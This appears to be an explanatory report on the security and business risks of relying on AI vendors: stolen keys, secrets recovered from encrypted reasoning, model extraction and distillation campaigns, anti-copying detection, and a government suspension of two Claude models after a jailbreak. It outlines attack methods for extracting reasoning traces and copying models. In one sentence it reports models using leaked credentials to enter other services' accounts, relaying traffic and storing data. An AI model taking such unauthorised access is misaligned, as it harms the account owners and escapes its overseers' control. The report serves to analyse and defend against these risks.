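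The simplest way to exploit a stolen key is to run models at the owner's expense or sell that access to others. Suppose the invented insurer normally spends €100 a day on model use, and a thief adds 50 times as much traffic. The bill rises by €5,000 a day, so if nobody notices for ten days, the insurer owes an extra €50,000.

A monthly spending limit of €10,000 would prevent most of that. But the thief would use it up in about two days, and the vendor would then refuse the insurer's own requests as well. A day without the claims assistant costs an assumed €100,000, twice as much as the ten days of stolen use. The limit helps only if somebody gets a warning before the money runs out and can replace the key quickly.

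A thief may find the stored files more valuable than free use of the model. The key's permissions determine what the thief can reach. A narrow key might only allow its holder to send requests to one model, while a broad one might also allow the holder to list and download uploaded documents, run the fine-tuned model or delete it. The invented insurer has a single, broad key, so a thief who had it could read the fraud manual. If the insurer cancelled the key in a hurry, every part of the assistant would stop until staff had installed a new one everywhere.

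One stolen key can also give access to others. According to noze, a shared internal account at Hugging Face had administrator rights by mistake, so one stolen credential gave the models control of several groups of servers. In noze's view, this and similar configuration errors mattered more to the outcome than the previously unknown software flaws the models exploited.

A breach at one vendor can also expose keys issued by another. In 2024 Hugging Face suspected that an intruder had reached secrets belonging to users of Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, according to Gülen (2024) in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*. Applications store such secrets to log in to other services. Hugging Face cancelled the keys it had issued itself, but if a user had stored another vendor's key, only that vendor or the user could cancel it.

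In July 2026, OpenAI's models similarly entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that people had left on the public internet. OpenAI found that the models had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

The hypothetical insurer has limited this danger by running its tool software on its own servers. If it switched to the vendor's ready-made connectors, an attacker who breached the vendor could reach the insurer's policy database and payment system.

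### Secrets in encrypted reasoning

Customers can also give away secrets in text they cannot read. Vendors often return a model's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software stores and sends back with the next request. Developers sometimes leave these blocks in when they publish records of their work with a model, for instance to show how they solved a problem.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found a flaw that let them recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not have the original reasoning, so they checked the length of the recovered text against the length the vendor billed for. On 120 programming problems, the two were usually about the same. A model inventing plausible reasoning would be unlikely to match the length so consistently, though the match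 does not prove that every word was right.

They then collected 315,320 encrypted blocks that people had published and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one credential for every 1,700 blocks. The items from genuine user sessions included 62 access keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Secrets were rare, but a thief could search a large collection automatically and would need only one working key.

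Some of the people affected had removed private details from the readable part of the record before publishing it, but the model had repeated those details in its reasoning. In other cases the user had never typed the information in that session, and the model had taken it from its memory of the user. If a developer at the invented insurer published a record of a test with a real claim, deleting the policyholder's name from the visible text might still leave it in the model's reasoning.

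Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the vendors and proposed fixes. A vendor's fix can stop people from decoding more blocks but cannot show whether somebody had already read a particular one, so anyone who has published such records still needs to replace the keys that the model saw.

### The vendor as a possible copier

Customers send their work to the vendor, so the vendor can see it without stealing anything. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned in 2026 of a "reverse information paradox", in which a company buying AI gives the vendor its proprietary knowledge as well as its money. The name seems to refer to an older paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a seller must reveal information before buyers can judge what it is worth, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

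The invented insurer's 40,000 past claims contain years of experienced handlers' judgements about which claims to pay. A vendor that trained its next base model on them could sell some of that skill to competing insurers, even though the original insurer had paid for the service that collected the claims.

Nadella advises customers to keep records of every use of a model, so that they can later train their own, and to keep their instructions, stored context and coding tools separate from any one vendor's model. *Nadella warns companies relying on one AI model may not survive* (Sunil, 2026) reports him saying that companies without this control "will not remain a firm" because they have outsourced their thinking. Microsoft would profit if customers took this advice, since its cloud business sells the kind of infrastructure he recommends. It has also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so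 it has some interest in their success too.

The leading vendors have long said that they do not train models on business customers' data by default, and a contract can set further limits. If a vendor keeps that promise, it gives up the most direct way to benefit from customers' data. But customers can hardly check, because one company's claims files would be a tiny part of a base model's training data and leave few visible traces. The promise also does not stop a vendor from noticing which tasks customers pay for and building a product to do them.

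Nadella's warning is a good reason to keep one's own records, as the invented insurer already does. The prediction that other firms will not survive is a much stronger claim, and Nadella offered no example of a company that had failed this way. A vendor that learned how to assess burst pipes would still lack an insurer's capital, licence and customers. However, if the retained records include the vendor's answers, training a model on them could break the vendor's rules against distillation.

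### When a vendor goes bankrupt

Stored data can also pass openly to a new owner. Suppose the invented insurer's vendor went bankrupt and another company bought its business. The stored files might be part of the reason for the purchase, and the buyer could be a company the insurer would never have chosen.

A contract could require the vendor to delete the insurer's files before any sale, but the insurer would be relying on a failing company, short of staff and money, to do it. The insurer could delete its uploaded documents itself while its account still worked, but probably not the vendor's logs or backup copies.

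The invented insurer has no copy of its adapter, so it would also lose the fine-tuned model if the buyer closed the fine-tuning service. It could train another one elsewhere with the 40,000 claims it still has, which would take time but would not require years of new decisions on claims. This danger is greatest with small vendors, which are more likely to fail.

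## Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction requires only a model's answers, which the vendor sells to its customers. Better security for the vendor's stored files therefore does not prevent it.

### From answers to a student model

Most copiers want one ability, such as writing software or assessing water damage, because copying everything a large model can do would take far too many questions. They collect questions that require that ability, send them to the original model (the teacher) and throw out the poor answers. They then train a second model (the student) on the remaining questions and answers. To test the student, they give both models new questions and compare the results.

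During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Tokens are the words and fragments of words in which models process text and vendors bill for it. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token, given the question and the earlier tokens. The sum covers every token of every saved answer. If the teacher's answer contains "refuse" where the student gave that word a 10% chance, the word adds 2.3 to the total, compared with 0.1 if the student gave it a 90% chance.

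Distillation had a narrower meaning when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced it in 2015. The student model learned to match all the probabilities that the teacher model gave to possible answers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that copiers cannot do this with a vendor's model because the vendor does not reveal enough of those probabilities.

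Hiding the probabilities mainly slows copying rather than preventing it. Suppose that, for one kind of claim, the teacher gives "pay" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%. Each answer shows only one of these words. But if the copier asks about a thousand such claims, about 300 answers will be "refuse", and minimising L pushes the student towards the same 70:30 split.

A model's hidden reasoning is more useful to a copier than its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach that answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that students trained on a model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries of it (summarised in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). However, copiers may not need the exact text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*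 (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports equivalent improvements from data that current services readily provide, once the student was trained further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

A teacher can also remove errors and duplicates from the student's training data, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. It can help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts, but the student still has to produce them, and Interconnects points out that this takes most of the computing. Someone who has the teacher's answers still needs a good deal of hardware and skill to copy it.

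### Exact copies and useful ones

Early research on extraction aimed at exact copies. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues attacked simple models on commercial services, including Amazon's. One type, logistic regression, combines d input numbers into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The model has d + 1 unknown numbers (the weights w and the constant b). Each query gives the copier one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns. If an insurer used a model like this to score claims for fraud on ten characteristics, and showed the exact probability each time, anyone able to query it could copy it perfectly with 11 well-chosen queries.

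*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2020) distinguishes two goals in copying a model. A copy has high accuracy if it gets the right answers, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Suppose the invented insurer's assistant decides 736 of the 800 test claims correctly, a copy decides 728 correctly, and both get the same 24 claims wrong. Their accuracy is almost equal, at 92% and 91%, but they disagree on 88 claims, so the copy's fidelity is 89%.

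A rival insurer would be happy with that copy. A fraudster would prefer fidelity, because they would use the copy to test false claims until one got past it, and that claim would be useful only if it also got past the original.

Methods for copying a model exactly by querying it have not kept up with the growth in model size. The best-known attack on a commercial language model, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024), recovered only the final layer. That layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, so an attacker who collects enough of them can work out h and then the layer itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attack cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make it harder.

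Meanwhile, copying useful behaviour has become much easier. Models used to answer with one number or label, but now often give pages of text with an explanation. Copiers can also start from an open-weight model that already reads, writes and reasons well, and teach it only what it lacks. However, Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told American senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but lets developers speed up or skip some phases of making their own (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

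### Copying the invented insurer's assistant

A customer's fine-tuned model is a smaller target than a vendor's general one, and often an easier one to copy. In terms of size, the invented insurer's adapter adds very little to the base model. In the low-rank method described earlier, a block of the fine-tuned model is

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the block from the base model and B and A are the two thin blocks in the adapter. A copier who already has W₀ needs to learn only B and A, which hold less than 1% as many numbers as W. They need not be the same numbers as the insurer's, as long as they have much the same effect.

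Getting W₀ is easy. If the base model is open-weight, the copier can download it. If it belongs to the vendor, the copier can open an account and pay for hosted fine-tuning on the same base model, as the insurer did. Keeping the weights secret protects the vendor, but its other customers can still use them as a starting point.

The copier also needs a way to question the assistant, which is harder because only the insurer's claims handlers see the drafts. A rival could learn a little from letters to policyholders, but it would need thousands of them. A stolen access key would let it question the assistant directly, particularly as the insurer has a single key that works for everything. It could also question a public version of the assistant, such as a chatbot that told policyholders whether their claim was likely to succeed.

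Suppose a dishonest rival has the key and asks about 40,000 claims, as many as the insurer used to train the adapter. Assume that each claim takes 15,000 tokens of input, because the instructions and documents go in twice, and 2,000 tokens of output, including hidden reasoning. Assume also that the vendor charges €4 per million input tokens and €20 per million output tokens. These are round numbers, not any vendor's price list. Then:

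cost = 40,000 × (15,000 × €4 + 2,000 × €20) ÷ 1,000,000 = 40,000 × €0.10 = €4,000

If prices were ten times higher or answers ten times longer, the total would still be at most €40,000. If a claims handler costs €40 an hour and spends half an hour on each claim, the original 40,000 decisions cost €800,000 in labour. The copier would get a rough imitation of that judgement for €4,000, or 0.5% of the labour cost. If the copier used a stolen key, the insurer would pay the €4,000.

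An organisation might not notice a rival copying its model this way. If the rival sent all 40,000 questions in one working week, traffic would rise to nine times its normal level and somebody would probably investigate. If the rival spread them over 200 working days, it would add only 200 questions a day to the usual 1,000, and the daily bill would rise from €100 to €120.

A copier may find the questions harder to get than the money. Lambert (natolambert) observes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting good questions is now often the hardest part of building this kind of training data. An ordinary thief would have to invent 40,000 believable claims, whereas a rival insurer already has real ones on file. This makes the rival the most capable copier as well as the one with the most to gain.

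The copy would reflect the assistant's answers at the time the rival collected them, including its mistakes. When the insurer adds a new repair price list to its document store, its assistant uses the new prices on the next claim, but the copy keeps using the old ones until the rival collects more answers and retrains it. The rival also would not get the tool software or the policy database.

The large campaigns that vendors have reported targeted general models, not one customer's fine-tuned version. The example therefore shows that copying an adapter would be cheap, but not that people are doing it.

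### The campaigns that vendors reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many accounts could have looked like ordinary busy users. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

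| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |

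The exchange counts and targets come from Anthropic. The last column applies Interconnects' assumption about the length of an exchange to each company separately. At the €20 per million tokens assumed above, the answers would have cost roughly €3 million to €8 million in total. The companies may have paid much less, because American security agencies say Chinese developers buy flat-rate subscriptions in bulk and share them.

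The three companies copied very different amounts. For comparison, one stage of training Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. MiniMax could have collected several times that amount, while DeepSeek's share would have been less than a fifth of it. Interconnects expected a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, draws a stronger conclusion from the same estimate. It argues that even divided among the three companies, the tokens outnumber by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion in one of the training sets for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. An equal division would give each company about 8 to 21 times as many tokens as that set contains. But the division was very unequal, and DeepSeek's share comes to between a quarter and three-fifths of the set.

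MiniMax's case is the most informative because Anthropic noticed it while it was happening. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a quick shift is hard to explain as the behaviour of thousands of unrelated users.

OpenAI reported a smaller campaign on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The copiers tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The activity began in early July, and on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, there were 15,000 suspicious users, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The copiers had exploited a flaw much like the one Panfilov and colleagues found in encrypted reasoning.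 They got the models to reveal protected text without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

A copier can spread the work so thinly that it comes to only four requests per user. The two days' requests amount to only about a thousandth of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but they could still have been valuable because each was meant to obtain the exact reasoning.

On 8 September, between these two reports, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three American agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. They also went much further, claiming that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. Stan notes in *US intelligence advisory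 names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that the agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

### How far the accusations hold up

Anthropic explained how it identified the companies but did not publish the records. It says it linked each company to the activity through network addresses and other details of the requests, matched some details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. If all this is accurate, it is good evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but gave no technical grounds. It told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

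The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and its post presents the copying as an argument for them. Some of the traffic may also have had another purpose, since MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for everyday software work, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Using it through fraudulent accounts would break Anthropic's rules but would not necessarily produce training data. Anthropic says, however, that the questions it counted were repetitive and concentrated in ways that normal work is not.

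The dates in the agencies' warning are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and another model, V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following January. Most of the 12 models came out after that, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original versions. It did release updated versions of both during 2025, which could account for some of the list. But the list also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. That is too late to count as mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong.

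The list for Moonshot has a different flaw. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would not normally be illicit. Perhaps the agencies merged several lists of models that each company had used for any purpose. These errors make the warning a poor guide to which Chinese models were trained on the answers of which American ones.

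Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July 2026 a White House adviser accused the company of copying Claude Fable 5 to make K3, and the agencies repeated the claim in September. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation, saying that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a leading model (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). natolambert also thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to be used in training K3, though it could help with later models. Copied answers are most useful early in the final phase of training, and much work follows.

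The reply is convincing about Fable 5 but does not address the earlier accusation. Moonshot could have copied older Claude models for months before July, as Anthropic had said in February. The reply is also one employee's post, not a company statement.

The evidence is strong that Chinese developers have copied American models on a large scale, as Toner also concludes. Three American vendors have separately reported it, and according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee about code that DeepSeek employees had written to get access to American models. The evidence on how much any particular model gained from copying is weak.

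CNAS infers a large benefit from the companies' behaviour, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to run such campaigns if they did not bring much benefit. The campaigns show that the companies expected some benefit, but they are weak evidence that it was large, because a company that spends far more on training might risk a few million euros for a small gain. CNAS also cites measurements by the research group Epoch AI, in which distillation improved models on particular tests.

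*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues, by contrast, that Chinese companies would not slow down much without copied data, although such data gives a model's reasoning a very efficient start. Interconnects adds that a strong teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse. Using them well is therefore a research problem, and Chinese companies still need good researchers to build good models.

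A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and compare the results. According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can do this, because they would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the copied answers, and each full training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where ordinary distillation ends

Everyone in the dispute accepts that some distillation is legitimate. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics routinely train on the answers of commercial models. Toner reports that people largely accept the academic practice as long as the researchers are not building a competitor. The dispute is over which distillation is illegitimate, and the main definitions differ on this.

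The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. OpenAI's definition covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to help train or improve another. CNAS applies the term only to distillation done for a foreign adversary or companies under its control.

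The invented insurer could easily meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose it trained its own small model, as a backup, on a year of letters drafted by the vendor's model. CNAS would not call that adversarial, because no foreign adversary is involved. Under OpenAI's definition it would be adversarial unless the vendor had given permission. Some vendors do allow this, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models into versions of their own.

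Copying a model by querying it may not be theft in law. According to Toner, the three vendors treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. She thinks that copying could perhaps count as acquiring trade secrets improperly if it recreated a competitor's training data. The experts Shen quotes object that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. When Anthropic made its accusations, it had not announced a lawsuit against any of the three companies, and commentators pointed out that it had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

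Vendors have also enforced their rules unevenly. According to Interconnects, American academics and makers of open models used to worry about the ban on training competing models, but vendors took no action against the smaller ones among them, and by late 2024 the worry had faded. A customer cannot safely assume that its own vendor will be as lenient, especially now that vendors are looking for people who copy their models.

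A company can also legally acquire copied abilities by training on another company's model. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose licence allowed this, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot had used Claude's answers to train Kimi, some of Claude's ability could have passed into Inkling without Thinking Machines breaking any agreement with Anthropic. Nobody has shown how much of Claude's ability, if any, reached Inkling this way.

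### What a copied model means for customers

When someone copies a vendor's model, the vendor's customers may lose an advantage over their competitors, because those competitors can now get similar ability more cheaply. The customers still keep their files and service.

A customer's loss from copying depends on how much it added to the vendor's model. Suppose a claim costs the invented insurer €20 in handlers' time without AI, €10 with the vendor's general model and €8 with its own fine-tuned assistant. The insurer then has a €12 lead per claim over a rival with no AI. If the rival gets a model about as good as the vendor's, the lead shrinks to €2 per claim, or about €500,000 a year on 250,000 claims. If the rival also copies the assistant, the lead disappears.

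However, the rival could have closed most of that gap without an illicit copy, by buying the same model from the same vendor on the first day. The insurer paid only about €0.10 a claim for the model, so a free copy would save the rival no more than that, compared with the €10 a claim it saves by using any good model. The insurer therefore has little to lose if someone copies the vendor's general model, but copying of its own assistant could cost it half a million euros a year.

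Cheap copies matter more where model use is a large part of the cost, as it can be in software development, or where the vendor refuses to serve some competitors. They also matter to companies whose products add little to a vendor's model. For example, a start-up might use a vendor's model and a page of instructions to write claims drafts, which it sells to small insurers for €2 each. Its margin would be high, but it would have almost no way to protect it. A competitor could become a customer, copy the start-up's drafts, and then charge 50 cents.

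There is little evidence that illicit copying causes this. Sequoia Capital reports that Western companies are building products on Chinese open-weight models, and Johnson describes those models as good enough for many users at little or no cost. But Sequoia is an investor arguing for American open models, and Ramp's payment data suggest that few businesses use open-source models. Even when such a model takes business from a product, it is unclear how much of the model's quality came from copying rather than its developers' own work.

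Some customers would gain from copying. A cheap open-weight copy gives the hypothetical insurer a possible fallback and more bargaining power with its vendor, although a copy can inherit the original model's weaknesses. Measures against copying can also inconvenience customers who have copied nothing.

The hardest parts of the insurer's system to copy are those that do not appear in a draft letter. Someone who collected every answer the assistant ever gave would still lack the agreed outcomes of the 800 test claims and the handlers' corrections to bad drafts. The insurer can use both to improve the assistant, and the copy would then fall behind.

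## How anti-copying measures, government orders and outages reach customers

To stop copying, a vendor has to identify copiers by their accounts and traffic, and some honest customers will look like copiers. Those customers can lose access or get worse answers even though nobody has taken anything from them.

### Honest customers who look like copiers

The September warning by the NSA, CISA and FBI also told vendors what to look for. CyberInsider lists the warning signs, and the invented insurer could set off every one of them in the course of ordinary business:

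| Warning sign | How the invented insurer could set it off |
|---|---|
| Automated activity around the clock | After a storm, the assistant works through a backlog of claims overnight |
| A new account that immediately reaches its usage limits | The insurer moves the assistant to a new account |
| One account in use from several network addresses | Several offices and servers share the single access key |
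| Business-scale traffic on a consumer subscription | Claims handlers use personal subscriptions at work |
| Coordinated behaviour across different access routes | The insurer buys from the vendor directly and through a cloud company |

The second sign is a problem for anyone with a fallback model. The insurer's account with a second vendor might be almost idle for months and then receive a thousand claims on the day the first vendor fails, a jump in use much like that of a copier's new account.

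Security Arsenal, a security firm, has published a detection rule that flags requests from common programming tools. The rule's notes list "legitimate server-to-server integrations" among its likely false alarms, and the insurer's claims program is one of these integrations.

No vendor appears to have published how often it wrongly flags honest customers. Even a low rate can affect many of them, because they far outnumber copiers. Suppose a vendor has 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number Anthropic reported, and 2 million honest ones, which is an assumption. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 20,000 honest ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would be honest. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, that would be 2,000 accounts, or about 8% of those flagged.

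The effect on the insurer depends on the vendor's response. The mildest response is an identity check, in which the insurer sends its company papers and waits. If the vendor blocks requests in the meantime, claims pile up. Closing the account is much worse, because the insurer would lose the assistant and the adapter that only the vendor holds, all at once. Customers who buy through resellers run an extra risk, because closing the accounts of a reseller like the one Anthropic described would cut off honest customers along with the copiers.

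Regional bans seem to work poorly against determined copiers. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American vendors tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. An honest customer without such contacts has fewer ways to regain access if the vendor blocks it by mistake. For example, if the vendor's software placed the insurer's network address in the wrong country, the vendor would refuse the assistant's requests. Vendors do not seem to publish error rates for these location checks.

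ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also want AI vendors, cloud platforms and resellers to share intelligence. This should help against copiers who spread their requests across several companies. But those companies could also share a mistaken suspicion about the insurer, which might then lose its main vendor and its fallback in the same week, though nobody has reported such a case.

### Answers that get worse without notice

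The agencies' most troubling suggestion for customers is that vendors "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful as training data, as quoted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The agencies suggest degrading answers only when the vendor has high confidence that it has found a copier, which should spare most honest customers. There is no public figure for how often vendors are wrong when they have high confidence.

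A customer notices a closed account within minutes but may not notice slightly worse answers for months. Some copiers run automatic quality checks to catch altered answers, according to CyberInsider. Altered answers are therefore more likely to fool an honest customer who never tests the model than the copiers they are meant for.

The invented insurer has a test set of 800 claims, of which its assistant normally decides 736 correctly. Chance alone could move that score by about eight. A fall to 712 would be a clear warning. A fall of eight would look like chance, but if it were real, it would mean about ten more wrong drafts a day at a thousand claims a day. Running the test more often would reveal smaller changes, but repeatedly sending the same 800 questions is also the kind of traffic that Anthropic associates with copying.

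Withheld reasoning affects every customer, not only those wrongly flagged as copiers. If the assistant recommends refusing a burst-pipe claim, the insurer cannot read the reasoning behind the recommendation. It can ask for an explanation, but the model writes that afterwards, and it may not match the original reasoning. Asking for many explanations could also make the vendor suspect copying. The Frontier Model Forum describes copiers who get a model to grade answers and then explain its grading method in full. An insurer that asked the vendor's model to mark draft letters and explain the marks would send very similar requests.

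### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a government order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a more restricted model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department putting both models under export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

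The order covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". To obey the order and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship. A billing address does not reveal that, and a company's access key may serve hundreds of employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

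All other Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Fortune (2026). But the order affected public bodies as well as businesses. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, and the EU lost an offer of access to Mythos that had taken weeks to negotiate.

The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon, whose chief executive passed on a researcher's finding. Reddie and Anthropic both say the jailbroken model was Fable, not Mythos. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said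 that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

None of these accounts describes theft of the weights or of customers' data. However, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). This is one anonymous source's account of a suspicion, and having access to a model does not mean having its weights.

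### Who had the better argument

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no model can currently resist every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

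Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the report that Anthropic shared. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers' prompts produced output that could help someone find vulnerabilities, and test scripts that could be turned into working attack demonstrations. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a reviewer who thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The two accounts are compatible, since finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. They support Anthropic's claim that the technique was commonplace, but they don't establish whether Fable was more dangerous than its competitors when someone used the technique.

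A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said this kind of letter did not require such a review, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The government has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot judge it.

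Lawyers and researchers doubted the directive's legal basis more than its motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends private letters telling a company it needs a licence, usually to sell chips or chip-making machines to particular buyers in China. It found the breadth of this letter unprecedented. According to the Miami Herald, the letter relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and export experts objected that the rules do not cover remote access. Foreign customers received only Fable's answers, while its weights stayed on Anthropic's computers. Reddie considers it unsettled whether existing law covers this kind of access. If it does, the government could cut off foreign customers of any American model at very short notice.

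### Legion's lawsuit and the government's reversal

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, sued the US government. It builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, whom the order was meant to exclude. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

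That is hard to accept as stated. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* points out that Fable 5 had been public for about three days when it disappeared. Legion could still use the other Claude models, and it must have run its business without Fable 5 before 9 June. Its more plausible complaint is that competitors might get ahead while it waited, although every Anthropic customer had lost the same model.

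On 26 June the government let listed American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days, the same length as the cut-off in the loss model above. The reversal gave Legion most of what it had asked for, and the court does not appear to have ruled in its case afterwards.

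### Losing a model and losing a vendor

Customers lost two models in June but kept their vendor. If the hypothetical insurer had been running its assistant on Fable 5, it could have switched to Opus 4.8 the same evening, provided it had already tested that older model. It would have kept its access key, contract and uploaded documents. A fine-tuned model would have been harder to replace. Its adapter would not have worked with Opus, so the insurer would have needed a second adapter ready or had to run Opus without one.

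A customer can therefore protect itself fairly easily against an order like this one by keeping a second model from the same vendor available, or by waiting before it moves important work to a new model. Waiting a month would have avoided any loss in June, but this is only one case, and other problems may appear later. Neither precaution helps if an order covers the whole vendor.

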